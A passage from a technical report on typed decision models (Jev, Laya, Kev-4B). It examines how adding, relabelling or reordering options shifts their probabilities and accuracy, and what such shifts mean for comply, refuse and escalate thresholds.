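Long lists can also reduce how much of each option's text the model receives. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes how Laya by default accepts 512 tokens per question and reserves 192 of them for the question and its options. Khan and colleagues worked out from the code how Laya handles a list that is too long. It first shortens any option of more than 48 tokens. If the options still total more than 176 tokens, it limits each one to 176 divided by the number of options, rounded down, or to 4 tokens if that is larger. The cuts remove text from the end of an option.

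Suppose a developer lists eleven actions of 16 tokens each, counting the marker, label and definition. They total exactly 176 tokens, so they all fit. Adding a twelfth action of the same length brings the total to 192, and Laya then cuts every action, including the original eleven, to 14 tokens. If the definition of "comply" ends in "contracts excluded", the cut could remove the words that protect the client's contract.

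To measure the effect, Khan and colleagues built questions with 24 options, each with a meaningless name and no informative words until the end. The released model answered 5% correctly, about the same as guessing. Laya's warning never appeared, because it reports only options that have become identical. Increasing the budget to 768 tokens raised the released model's accuracy to 17% and the fine-tuned version's from 4% to 38%. With 24 short options, which fit in the normal budget, the larger budget made no difference on any of 468 questions.

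A list of comply, refuse and escalate loses no text unless one of the three options is longer than 48 tokens. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, reports that Jev allows 64,000 tokens per request, so lists of ordinary length are unlikely to reach that limit.

### Labels and definitions

Azizi and colleagues tested whether an option's short label or its written definition determines the model's answer. They generated support tickets and wrote a policy for each test, such as escalating a ticket if the customer is on the Enterprise plan and wants a refund. One option's definition stated the policy, and the other's stated its opposite. The labels were either "escalate" and "hold" or uninformative ones, such as A and B.

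Laya Typed-Decisions chose correctly on 74% of tickets when the options were labeled "escalate" and "hold", and on 89% when they were labeled A and B with the same definitions. The meaningful labels made the model follow the policy less often. When the researchers swapped "escalate" and "hold" so that they contradicted the definitions, another version of Laya fell from 79% to 53%, close to guessing. Laya Typed-Decisions rose from 74% to 84% with the same swap, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

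VON, another open model with a similar encoder, scored 85% with every set of labels. The difference comes from how the two programs write an option into the input. Laya writes the label, a colon and the definition, whereas VON writes only the definition and uses the label afterwards to name the answer. The researchers removed the labels from Laya's input and added them to VON's, without retraining either model. Changing the labels then had no effect on Laya, and Laya Typed-Decisions scored 89% with every set, while VON became sensitive to them. Only one line of code differed within each comparison, so this is strong evidence that including labels in the input causes the sensitivity.

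Laya could therefore score "refuse" and "decline" differently even with identical definitions, because changing the word changes the encoder's input. Azizi and colleagues did not test that pair. A difference in scores would not in itself violate IIA, since a model that scores each option alone could also score one word higher while keeping the odds between any two options constant across lists.

Leaving out informative labels lowers accuracy. On ordinary classification tasks, where a label such as "positive" already describes the class, removing the labels lowered the accuracy of Laya Typed-Decisions from 85% to 81%. Removing the definitions while keeping the labels had almost no effect.

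How specifically each option is defined can also affect the model's choice. In an early version of the policy test, one definition stated the policy and the other was only "none of the above applies". Swapping A and B between the two definitions changed the accuracy of Laya Typed-Decisions by 6.6 percentage points, which looked like a preference for a letter or position. The difference disappeared when both definitions were about equally specific. A developer who defines "refuse" in a full sentence and "comply" as "anything else" could introduce a similar bias.

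### Training for calibrated decisions

Training determines how a model uses the information in its input. Laya's training follows Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, the method TypeSafe named as Jev's. According to the summary of the published recipe in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, the trainer makes small random changes to the option scores for each training question, which produces several slightly different sets of probabilities. It rewards each set according to the correct answer and adjusts the model towards the sets that did better than the group's average. Training also pulls the probabilities towards those of a teacher.

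The reward is a proper scoring rule, so its average is highest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. One component is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose 60 of 100 indistinguishable requests warrant refusal and the other 40 warrant compliance. A model that always gives "refuse" a probability of 0.60 averages 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or −0.67, on this component. Giving it 0.50 averages −0.69, and giving it 0.90 averages −0.98, because each of the 40 requests that warrant compliance then scores ln 0.1, or −2.30.

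Each reward depends on one list and one correct answer. The published recipe has no term that compares the model's responses to the same request under two lists, so it does not directly reward keeping the odds constant, or changing them correctly, when an action is removed. A model could match the frequencies well on the training lists and still respond badly to a new one.

### Jev's undisclosed design

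TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, size, training data or reward, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* points out. Laya imitates Jev's interface, so its pipeline is not evidence of how Jev works inside. Azizi and colleagues left Jev out of their experiments for the same reason. They cite an earlier study by Sun and colleagues in which renaming the options changed Jev's answers, but nobody outside TypeSafe can check whether the cause is the one Azizi and colleagues found in Laya.

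Rajput and colleagues consider Jev's behaviour consistent with a model that encodes the options of each question together, though they acknowledge that they did not test this mechanism directly. Options that received almost no probability still changed Jev's odds, which would not happen if Jev gave each option a separate, fixed score and then normalised the scores. The effect persisted when the researchers gave the options neutral names and moved the original labels into the descriptions, so the names alone do not explain it. Unrelated questions in the same call had no measurable effect.

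A temperature that depends on the number of options could explain part of the effect, but on a three-option list it would multiply the log-odds by the same factor whichever third option the researchers added. Rajput and colleagues instead found that a label resembling the wrong answer moved the odds towards the correct one, while a label resembling the correct answer had no clear effect when they listed it last. Some of the list's content must therefore affect Jev's scores. This could happen in an encoder like Laya's or in a prompt readout, and these tests cannot distinguish between them.

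## Adding one option

Rajput and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether adding an option changes the odds between the options already on a list. They sent Jev 299,463 calls, including 15,000 to check that the model had not drifted during the run, at a total cost of $6.79. They pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses, test items and analysis code before taking any measurements. With so many comparisons, it would otherwise have been easy to pick the ones that looked interesting.

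### Texts and added labels

Jev labeled short texts from three public datasets. BANKING77 contains messages to a bank, sorted into 77 purposes. CLINC150 contains requests to a digital assistant, sorted into 150 purposes, and AG News contains news items on four topics. The researchers used 1,000 texts each from BANKING77 and CLINC150, and 500 from AG News as a control.

The researchers first gave Jev each text with the full set of labels, in two random orders. The wrong label with the highest average probability became the rival. In the main experiment, the list held the correct label and this rival, either alone or with one more label.

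The added label was one of five kinds. The examples below are invented for a message in which a customer asks where a new card is. The correct label is "card arrival" and the rival is "card delivery estimate".

| Added label | Example |
|---|---|
| Unrelated, from another dataset | sports |
| Random, from the same dataset | exchange rate |
| Similar to the correct label | card activation |
| Similar to the rival | transfer timing |
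| Paraphrase of the rival | expected card delivery time |

A small language model that measures similarity of meaning picked the similar labels.

Most of the texts were easy for Jev. Because it rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the log-odds would be uninformative for a text where one label gets almost all the probability. The researchers therefore measured shifts only on "contested" texts, where the correct label and the rival had each received a probability of at least 0.05 in the first round. That left 319 texts from BANKING77, 254 from CLINC150 and 74 from AG News, about a quarter of the total.

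Each text required 46 calls. In six of them, Jev received the two-label list, three times in each order. Each of the five added labels took another eight calls, one for each of the six possible orders of the three labels and a second for each of the two orders that put the added label last.

### Separating a shift from noise

Jev can give different answers to identical calls. On contested texts, the log-odds from two identical calls typically differed by about 0.1 nats. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early research on these systems, cites another test in which repeating identical calls changed 4 of 510 labels. A difference between a two-label list and a three-label list could therefore be noise. Averaging the absolute sizes of many such differences would still overstate the effect, because noise in either direction increases the average.

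Rajput and colleagues began with the log-odds of the correct label, A, against the rival, B:

L = ln((P(A) + 0.005) / (P(B) + 0.005))

The small constant keeps the formula usable when Jev returns a probability of 0.00. L is the average over two calls, one with A listed before B and one with B before A, so any preference for the earlier label cancels out. The measured shift, ΔL, is L with the added label minus L without it.

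They then calculated a "squared excess" for each text:

y = ΔL² − (n₃² + n₂²) / 2

Here n₃ is the difference between two identical runs of the three-label list, and n₂ is the same for the two-label list. Suppose L is 1.40 and then 1.20 on the three-label list, and 1.10 and then 1.00 on the two-label list. The shift between the first runs is 0.30, and its square is 0.09. The repeat differences n₃ and n₂ are 0.20 and 0.10, with squares of 0.04 and 0.01, so the formula subtracts 0.025 and gives 0.065.

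The subtraction works because differences between the two lists and differences between runs of the same list contain, on average, the same amount of noise. Call the true shift δ, and let σ₃² and σ₂² be the variances of the noise in one run of each list. If the noise is independent between runs and averages zero, ΔL² averages δ² + σ₃² + σ₂². Two runs of the same list differ only by noise, so n₃² averages 2σ₃² and n₂² averages 2σ₂². Half their sum averages σ₃² + σ₂², and subtracting it from ΔL² leaves δ² on average.

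For a single text, y can be negative by chance. The researchers averaged y over many texts and took the square root to get the root-mean-square (RMS) shift, which is the typical size of the shift regardless of direction. On simulated data with no true shift, their statistic correctly averaged zero, while subtracting the size of the noise from the size of the measured shift gave a figure that was too high.

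### What the added labels did

In both main datasets, all five kinds of label changed the odds by more than noise would produce (the RMS noise was 0.15 to 0.17 nats). In the table, a positive average shift means the odds moved towards the correct label. The averages combine the two main datasets, and the last two columns come from BANKING77.

| Added label | RMS shift in nats (BANKING77 / CLINC150 / AG News) | Average shift, added label last | Average shift, added label first | Texts with a changed top choice | Probability taken |
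|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.17 | +0.05 | −0.01 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Random | 0.20 / 0.21 / 0.24 | +0.03 | +0.05 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.31 / 0.26 / 0.24 | +0.01 | +0.10 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Similar to the rival | 0.32 / 0.24 / 0.25 | +0.10 | +0.18 | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.52 / 0.43 / 0.56 | +0.36 | +0.57 | 14.7% | 10.4% |

The unrelated label gives the clearest evidence against independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The label could not be correct and took at most 0.1% of the probability. Normalisation alone would have lowered a probability of 0.700 to 0.699 and left the odds between the original options unchanged. Instead, their log-odds changed by about 0.2 nats.

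For unrelated labels, the average shift in the odds is much smaller than the RMS shift, because the odds rose for some texts and fell for others, and these changes mostly cancel out. Over all the texts, accuracy was 0.855 with two labels and between 0.853 and 0.861 with three. The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed accuracy, was 0.077 with two labels and barely changed with three. A developer who checked only accuracy and calibration after lengthening a list would miss the changes in the probabilities assigned to labels for individual texts.

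The similar labels had a more consistent effect. A label resembling the rival took probability mainly from the rival, which raised the odds of the correct label. A label resembling the correct one had no detectable effect on those odds when it came last, and raised them on average when it came first. If similarity worked equally in both directions, this label should have lowered the odds, so the similarity account fits only the results for labels resembling the rival.

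Rajput and colleagues based their main estimates on lists with the added label last. Similar labels and paraphrases cause smaller shifts in that position, so developers who put new options at the top or in random places will probably see larger shifts.

This effect is separate from a general preference for the label listed first. Across all texts, the average probability Jev gave the correct label changed by less than 0.01 depending on whether it came before or after the rival. Position had a larger effect on other tasks. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), Jev's first-position effect was −2.3 percentage points on one dataset and −6.1 on another.

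One extra label rarely changed Jev's top choice. In BANKING77, adding a label that was not a paraphrase changed the top choice for 5% to 6% of texts, compared with about 1% between identical calls. The 5% to 6% includes any text whose top choice changed in either of two orders, which slightly exaggerates the difference. Among contested texts, these labels changed the top choice for 14% to 16%. Adding a paraphrase changed it for 15% of all BANKING77 texts and 31% of contested ones, although some of those changes may only have been from the rival to its paraphrase.

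A shift in probabilities is more likely to move an action across a threshold than to change which action ranks first. Rajput and colleagues calculate that a shift of 0.3 nats moves a probability of 0.70 to about 0.63 or 0.76, depending on the direction. The log-odds of 0.70 against 0.30 are 0.85, and the shift changes them to 0.55 or 1.15. Since 0.3 nats is a typical shift, the probabilities for some texts will move further.

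### A paraphrase of the rival

Luce's rule predicts that a clone takes probability from every option, while elimination by aspects predicts that it takes probability only from the option it copies. Rajput and colleagues compared these predictions with Jev's average probabilities on 547 contested texts, after leaving out paraphrases closer in meaning to the correct label than to the rival.

| | Correct label | Rival | Paraphrase |
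|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.66 | 0.34 | not listed |
| Luce's rule | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Jev | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The correct label kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the combined probability of the rival and its paraphrase, instead of half. Jev treated the two wordings as close substitutes but usually scored the original higher. The paraphrase scored higher for 25% of texts.

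How close Jev comes to Luce's rule or elimination by aspects depends on the measure. The log-odds of the correct label against the original rival rose by 0.365 nats, 53% of the 0.69 that elimination by aspects predicts. Against the rival and paraphrase combined, they fell by 0.11. Luce's rule predicts a fall of 0.69 and elimination by aspects predicts no change, so Jev is 84% of the way to elimination by aspects on this measure. The second measure is more useful to a developer who adds up the probabilities of options with the same meaning, because it shows that duplicating the rival only slightly lowered the correct label's odds against the pair.

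### Kev-4B and the prompt readout

The researchers ran the same test on their own computer with Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, and a prompt readout from Qwen3.5-4B-Base. Both give the same output when a call is repeated, so any change comes from the list.

| | Kev-4B | Jev | Prompt readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS shift from one added label, in nats | 0.01–0.03 | 0.20–0.56 | 0.70–1.10 |
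| Average shift, label similar to the rival | +0.004 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Average shift, paraphrase of the rival | +0.005 | +0.36 | +0.02 |
| Correct label against rival and paraphrase combined | −0.56 | −0.11 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy with two labels, contested texts | 0.747 | 0.729 | 0.549 |

Kev-4B follows Luce's rule almost exactly. Its odds between the original labels hardly change, and a paraphrase of the rival takes a large share of probability from the correct label. The fall of 0.56 nats is smaller than the 0.69 expected for an exact copy, as would happen if the paraphrases scored slightly lower than the originals.

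The prompt readout's average shift for the paraphrase was also close to Luce's rule, at +0.02, but its RMS shifts show that the odds moved by roughly 1 nat for a typical text, up for some and down for others. If only average shifts were reported, the prompt readout would look nearly perfect, even though it was the least stable of the three systems.

The readout was barely better than guessing between two labels, so it may have been unstable partly because the model had weak preferences. A larger model, or one trained to follow instructions, might do better. The accuracy figures are also a poor way to rank the three systems, because the researchers chose these texts because they were hard for Jev.

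### Other questions in the same call

*Jev-IDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, reports that Jev is documented as evaluating the questions in one call independently. Rajput and colleagues checked this with 30,000 calls on 1,000 texts. They asked the two-label question alone and then in the same call as up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions. In other versions, they added a question about one of the two labels, placed the two-label question last, or gave it an identifier that named the correct answer.

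None of this had a measurable effect. The average probability of the correct label changed by less than 0.0006 in all nine conditions, far below the preset limit of 0.02. The RMS shift for individual texts was below 0.003. There was still ordinary noise, since three identical calls did not all return the same probabilities for 39.5% of texts.

Adding an option therefore affects only the question it is added to. If this also holds for actions, the office developer could add the question "Does the contract contain client data?" to the same call without changing the model's choice between complying and refusing, but adding "book a meeting room" to the list of actions might change it.

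### Earlier experiments with decoys and nudges

Research on people suggests that adding a similar option can also help the one it resembles. In 1982, the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described the attraction effect. The added option, called a decoy, is worse than one original option, the target, in every respect, but worse than the other in only some respects. People then choose the target more often. With Jev's labels, adding one similar to the rival weakened the rival, whereas the attraction effect would have strengthened it.

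Older language models often showed the attraction effect. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested models on choices between products, such as a phone for 130 dollars with a quality rating of 40 and one for 350 dollars with a rating of 60. Adding a decoy that was worse than the expensive product made GPT-4 choose the expensive product 38 percentage points more often. A decoy for the cheaper product had almost no effect (5 points). Flan-T5, an open model from Google, became 18 points less likely to choose the expensive product when its decoy was added. It had chosen that product nearly every time without a decoy, so the share had almost no room to rise.

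Hiring decisions showed a steadier pattern. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pick a candidate for each of six jobs. For a nursing post, one applicant, the target, had three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and another had six and three. The decoy had two and five, which was worse than the target on both counts but better than the other applicant on patient care. When the researchers averaged over all six orders of the candidates, adding the decoy raised the target's chance of selection for every job with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4.

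A rise of this kind violates regularity as well as IIA, because an existing option gained probability when the list grew. A detailed prompt warning about decoys did not reliably remove the effect. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only if the two candidates had the same gender, which suggests the effect depends on the model treating them as comparable.

Jev's results may also differ because its options are harder to compare. The weaker nurse is clearly worse than another candidate on the same two scales, while "transfer timing" is not a worse version of "card delivery estimate". *JevBench* (2026), a set of consistency tests for decision models, excludes decoys for a related reason. Any answer that fits the decoy also fits its target, so the options are not mutually exclusive and the rule of constant odds does not apply.

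Later studies tested nudges instead of decoys. Nudges change how a choice looks without forbidding any option. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) includes a small experiment in which AI agents chose among three products. A nudge towards one product raised its share of choices by 5 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and up to 25 for Claude Sonnet 4, although the smallest effects were not statistically significant. Being first on the list lowered a product's share by 16 to 37 points, a larger effect than most of the nudges had.

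*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compared fourteen language models with people in a game. The player sees a table of baskets with hidden prizes, pays to reveal some of the values, and picks a basket. When the game offered one basket as the default, people picked it 88% of the time, compared with 51% for the same basket when there was no default. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and two other models took the default every time it was offered.

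In one version of the game, after the player makes a provisional choice, the game suggests a new basket with one valuable prize already visible. People switched to it 25% of the time, many models 42% to 77% of the time, and o3 Mini 7% of the time. This is weaker evidence about added options than the test of Jev, because the new basket is recommended and may really be better, and because the switching rate doesn't measure the odds of choosing one old basket over another.

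Stronger reasoning models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, responded to defaults and suggestions about as much as people did, but this stability was expensive. In the default task, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much with low reasoning effort as with minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much with medium effort. Decision models return an answer without writing out any reasoning, so a developer who uses them for speed and price cannot get this stability by paying for more reasoning. Cherep and colleagues caution that their game is artificial and does not show how large the effects would be in everyday use.

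### From labels to refusals

The test of Jev covers only one version of one product, jev-1.13.0, on tasks that have one correct label and list the options by name only. Its shift estimates do not cover the three-quarters of texts that were easy for Jev. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped design the study and write the analysis code, drafted the paraphrases and checked a sample of the similar labels. A separate Claude reviewer recomputed the main results from the raw responses, but no human reviewer checked the materials.

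Other possible sources of error look smaller. The run stopped for about six hours when the account ran out of credit, but repeating the two-label calls at the end gave the same average log-odds to within 0.001 nats. The pattern also held after excluding texts on which the rival had received a probability below 0.10. Khan and colleagues found that IIA also fails in Laya, so the result does not depend on one company's hidden design.

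None of these experiments let a model choose between complying, refusing and escalating, so applying their results to that choice is conjecture. Lists of actions do change in practice, as developers add or remove an agent's tools. Roitman notes that a model that violates IIA may then choose differently among the unchanged tools, even for requests unrelated to the update.

With the night-time list, the office assistant gives comply a probability of 0.25 and refuse 0.75. Suppose the developer adds "book a meeting room" and the odds between the two original actions shift by 0.3 nats, as they did for some labels in BANKING77. Refuse then either falls to about 0.69 or rises to about 0.80, depending on the direction of the shift. If the threshold for automatic refusal is 0.7, the software would no longer refuse at 0.69. A shift of 0.2 nats, which is more typical for an unrelated label, would leave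 refuse at 0.71 or above, so the software would still refuse.

Adding an option that duplicates an existing one would probably matter more. Suppose complying is the right action, "refuse" is the competing action, and the developer adds "decline". If Jev treats actions like labels, "comply" would keep nearly all its probability and "refuse" would lose some to "decline". A threshold on "refuse" alone would then block fewer requests, which is an improvement here. Where refusing is the right action, the same change could let through a request that the software should have blocked. No measurement supports a prediction for that case, because Rajput and colleagues paraphrased only the wrong label.

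The effect of adding "escalate" is hard to predict because the option resembles both "refuse" and "comply". Like "refuse", it keeps the contract from leaving the company straight away, which suggests it should take probability mainly from "refuse". But as with "comply", the employee may still get what they asked for. Unlike the news topics in the banking lists, "escalate" can be the right answer and take a large share of the probability. Nobody appears to have published a test that adds or removes "escalate" while keeping the requests, the question and the other descriptions the same.

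Such a test could also include a worse version of the option, such as "escalate after a week's delay". If the model behaved like the recruiters in the hiring study, adding the delayed version would make immediate escalation more likely. If it behaved like Jev with labels similar to the rival, the delayed version would take probability from immediate escalation. So a developer who adds the delayed version can't tell in advance whether more or fewer requests will reach a person promptly.

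## Longer lists and the order of options

An agent that operates software may need a much longer list of options than comply, refuse and escalate. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested a computer-use agent whose model chose what to click from an average of 110 on-screen items. A longer list gives the model more ways to be wrong and can change the relative odds of the original options. It can also move those options to new positions, which separately affects the model's choice.

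### Jev with up to 255 options

Rajput and colleagues extended their test of Jev from one added label to as many as 253. For each of 1,000 texts, they started with the correct label and its rival, then added labels in steps until the list reached 255, the most Jev accepts. They kept all the earlier labels at each step, with the original two at the top. In one series, the added labels were unrelated to the text, such as types of encyclopedia entry and names of emotions. In the other, they came from the same dataset until its labels ran out, so the longest "related" lists also contained unrelated labels.

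| Options on the list | 4 | 16 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS shift in nats, unrelated labels | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| RMS shift in nats, related labels | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average shift in nats, unrelated labels | +0.06 | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| Probability taken by unrelated labels | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| Accuracy, unrelated labels | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.0% | 81.4% |
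| Accuracy, related labels | 85.5% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 83.9% |

The shifts were measured on 283 contested texts, and accuracy on all 1,000. Jev's accuracy was about 85% with only two labels. Adding 253 unrelated labels lowered it by four percentage points, and adding related labels lowered it by less than two.

The probabilities changed far more than the accuracy. A shift of 1 nat moves a probability of 0.70 down to 0.46 or up to 0.86. Normalisation explains little of the change, because the 253 unrelated labels together took 6.8% of the probability, which would have lowered 0.70 only to 0.65.

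The shift kept growing up to 255 options, but the first additions had the largest effect. Adding two unrelated labels produced an RMS shift of 0.26 nats, while going from 128 options to 255 increased it by only 0.06 nats. A developer therefore cannot assume that adding only a few options is safe.

Suppose Jev treats actions as it treats labels. On the night-time list, refuse has a probability of 0.75 and comply 0.25, and the office developer adds 30 unrelated tasks. The typical shift at 32 options with unrelated labels is 0.68 nats, which would lower refuse's share of the two actions' combined probability to 0.60, below the threshold of 0.7, or raise it to 0.86.

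Accuracy can fall on long lists even when the odds between labels stay constant. On the contested texts, lengthening the list from two labels to 255 with unrelated labels lowered Kev-4B's accuracy from 75% to 58% and Jev's from 73% to 63%. Kev-4B gives each label a fixed score, so each extra label is another chance for a wrong one to outscore the correct one. In a model that reads the labels together, the rest of the list can lower a wrong label's score.

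### How fast accuracy falls in Laya

Jev's accuracy test began with labels that Jev already tended to confuse, so the extra labels rarely became the top choice. In November 2026, Khan and colleagues measured how Laya's accuracy falls when the wrong options are chosen at random. For each text, they shuffled the wrong options and added them one by one, so each list again contained the shorter ones. They tested the released model and a version they had fine-tuned, using 12 support-ticket topics, 12 human-resources (HR) categories, those 24 labels combined, and 35 labels from five label sets.

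In most of these tests, accuracy followed a simple formula:

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = a − c × ln(K − 1)

K is the number of options, a is the log-odds of a correct answer with two options, and c measures how much the extra options reduce accuracy. These log-odds compare right answers with wrong ones across many texts, whereas the earlier log-odds compared two options on a single text.

Under Luce's rule, if the correct option has strength v and each of the K − 1 wrong options has strength w, the odds of choosing correctly are v / ((K − 1) × w). The log odds are ln(v / w) − ln(K − 1), so c is 1. If extra options never caused an error, c would be 0. Khan and colleagues found values of c between 0.68 and 0.88 for both models on all four label sets.

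A value below 1 makes sense if some wrong options are much more tempting than others, because a typical added option then does less harm than the most tempting one already listed. To check this, the researchers also had Laya choose between the correct option and each wrong option separately. The strength of the strongest wrong option better predicted which long-list answers would be wrong than did the number of wrong options that beat the correct one.

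Suppose a model is right 95% of the time with two options, and c is 0.8. Its odds of a correct answer are 19 to 1. Three options divide those odds by 2^0.8 (1.74), giving 10.9 to 1, or 92% accuracy. Twelve options divide the original odds by 11^0.8 (6.81), giving 2.8 to 1, or 74%. The released Laya also started at 95% on support-ticket topics, so we can compare its results with the formula's.

| Options on the list | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
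|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with c = 0.8 | 95% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| Released Laya, measured | 95% | 93% | 90% | 84% | 82% | 74% |

The match only illustrates the formula, because 0.8 is close to the value Khan and colleagues fitted to the same task. To test the formula, they fitted it to lists of up to six options and used it to predict the results for longer lists. Excluding the 35-label set, the average error was 0.6 percentage points for lists of 7 to 12 options. For 16 to 24 options it was 1.2 points, compared with 6.7 for a rule in which each doubling of the list subtracts the same number of points.

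The value of c also carried over to a new task. The researchers took c from the support-ticket topics, measured accuracy on the HR labels with only two options, and used both to predict accuracy on every longer HR list. The predictions were off by an average of 0.7 points for the released model and 0.3 points for the fine-tuned one, which had never trained on HR labels.

The formula overestimated accuracy on the 35-label set. With all 35 options, it predicted 50% for the released model and 69% for the fine-tuned one, but they scored 42% and 54%. Part of the problem was that the formula could be fitted to only two list lengths, 2 and 4. Using the value of c from the support tickets reduced the errors, but the prediction for the fine-tuned model was still 10 points too high. The fine-tuned model's accuracy also varied greatly by subject, from 80% on the support tickets to 31% and 40% on two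 other kinds of text it had trained on. Giving the options more room in the input barely helped, so lost text does not explain most of the shortfall.

The same AI model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote and labelled all the test texts. A second AI model agreed with 94% of the support-ticket labels and 97% of the HR labels, but the two models could make the same mistakes, and no person checked the labels. The results also cover only one family of models, with wrong options drawn at random. An office developer would choose actions deliberately, and some would be close alternatives, such as "refuse" and "ask for a reason first". The formula could underestimate the damage from adding such actions.

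### Shifts in opposite directions

Khan and colleagues also measured the gap between the scores of the correct option and one randomly chosen wrong option as the list grew. Each doubling of the list widened this gap by an average of 0.24 to 0.54 nats in the released model and 0.80 to 2.07 nats in the fine-tuned one. Those figures are for raw scores, which are divided by the temperature before a caller sees the log-odds. At the fine-tuned model's temperature of 5, the log-odds rose by only 0.16 to 0.41 nats per doubling.

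Adding options therefore moved Laya's odds towards the correct answer, while long lists of unrelated labels moved Jev's odds away from it. The result for the released Laya surprised the researchers, who had expected a negative shift.

List length may explain some of the disagreement. Khan and colleagues measured the shift on lists of at most 12 options. Jev's average shift was +0.06 nats at 4 options, +0.01 at 8 and −0.04 at 16, and became clearly negative only on longer lists. Even so, Jev's average was near zero at lengths where Laya's was clearly positive.

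The studies also compared the correct label with different wrong options. Rajput and colleagues used the strongest wrong label and texts on which Jev was undecided, with typical odds of about 2 to 1. Khan and colleagues used a random wrong option and included easy texts, so the released Laya's score gaps averaged 3.6 to 5.3 nats with two options. If a longer list increased all of Laya's score gaps by the same percentage, these large gaps would grow a lot and small ones would hardly change. Neither study tested this explanation, and it would not account for Jev's shift towards the wrong label.

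Unrelated labels probably don't fully explain the difference either. When Khan and colleagues mixed support-ticket topics with HR categories, many of the added options came from the wrong subject, yet Laya's shift was still positive. For related labels, Rajput and colleagues reported the size of Jev's shift at each list length but not its average direction, so the closest comparison is missing. Testing both models with the same texts, rivals and added labels would show whether the difference comes from the models or the tests.

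The shift has little effect on which answer Laya chooses. Khan and colleagues measured how often the correct option beat every other option in pairwise comparisons, and this rate was within 4.7 percentage points of the accuracy on the full list. But when they combined the pairwise odds into a probability for the correct option, it differed from the full-list probability by an average of 9 to 23 points. A developer who tests "refuse" against each of the other actions separately could therefore predict roughly how often the model will refuse correctly, but not the probability it will assign to "refuse" when all the actions are listed.

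### Reordering the same list

If the developer inserts "book a meeting room" at the top of the office list, the comply option moves from first place to second. If the model's answer then changes, the cause could be the new action or the new positions. To measure the effect of position alone, researchers shuffle a list without changing its contents and count how often the model picks a different option. This frequency is called the flip rate.

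Shuffling the options changes a model's answer more often when the list is longer. Huang and colleagues took prompt readouts from two language models and lengthened the lists by adding wrong labels to the same questions. One shuffle changed 4% of answers with two options, 9% with eight and 14% with twenty. They also tested commercial and open decision models on five sets of questions. The table shows results for two of the sets and the average of all five.

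| Model | Flip rate, banking messages (20 options) | Flip rate, exam questions (10 options) | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 3.0% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| Mercury Decide | 3.7% | 22.3% | 9.8% |
| Kev 9B | 7.0% | 31.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.9% | 27.7% | 13.2% |
| Laya | 29.3% | 54.9% | 30.6% |

The exam questions had half as many options as the banking messages but much higher flip rates, so difficulty can matter more than the number of options. GPT-6 Luna gives the same answer when a caller repeats a request, so all its flips come from the order. A small part of Jev's flip rate may be noise. Models that score each option separately avoid the problem. *Joint or Per-Option?* reports that reordering changed between 12% and 23% of answers from six small encoders that read the options together, and none from an encoder that scored them one at a time.

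Flip rates are hard to compare across studies, partly because studies test different numbers of orders. On the 12 support-ticket topics, Khan and colleagues found that the released Laya chose different options under two random orders for 12% of texts. Over 24 orders, it was right in some orders and wrong in others for 31% of texts. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) gives a flip rate of 33% for uncorrected prompt readouts on tasks with 20 options, about twice what Huang and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B with 20 options.

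Qwen3-8B's confidence in its answer from the full list is a poor guide to whether shuffling the options will change that answer. Huang and colleagues also had the model judge each option separately, which gave a measure of certainty that did not depend on order. When the leading option had less than 0.8 of the probability on this measure, a shuffle changed more than a third of the answers. When it had at least 0.999, a shuffle changed 7%. Yet the average top probability from the full list ranged only from 93% for the least certain questions to 99.5% for the most certain. Longer lists left the model uncertain more often, which helps explain why shuffling changes more answers as lists grow.

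Reordering options that the model has effectively ruled out can still change its answer. With 20 options, Huang and colleagues kept Qwen3-8B's three leading candidates in place and shuffled only the other 17. This changed 15% of the answers, compared with 18% for a full shuffle. If the same happens with actions, rearranging the other tools in an agent's list could change its choice even if comply, refuse and escalate stayed at the top.

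Part of the apparent effect of list length can also come from the position of the correct option. On the HR labels, the fine-tuned Laya's accuracy fell by 11.2 percentage points when the list grew from 2 to 12 options. On the 12-option lists, its accuracy fell by about 7.6 points as the correct option moved from first place to last. Placing the correct option at random would therefore lower accuracy by about 3.8 points on average compared with listing it first, about a third of the total loss. The evidence for this trend is tentative because Khan and colleagues looked for it only after their planned test had found a position effect in just one of six cases, and because it did not appear for the support tickets.

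### Repeatable answers that depend on the order

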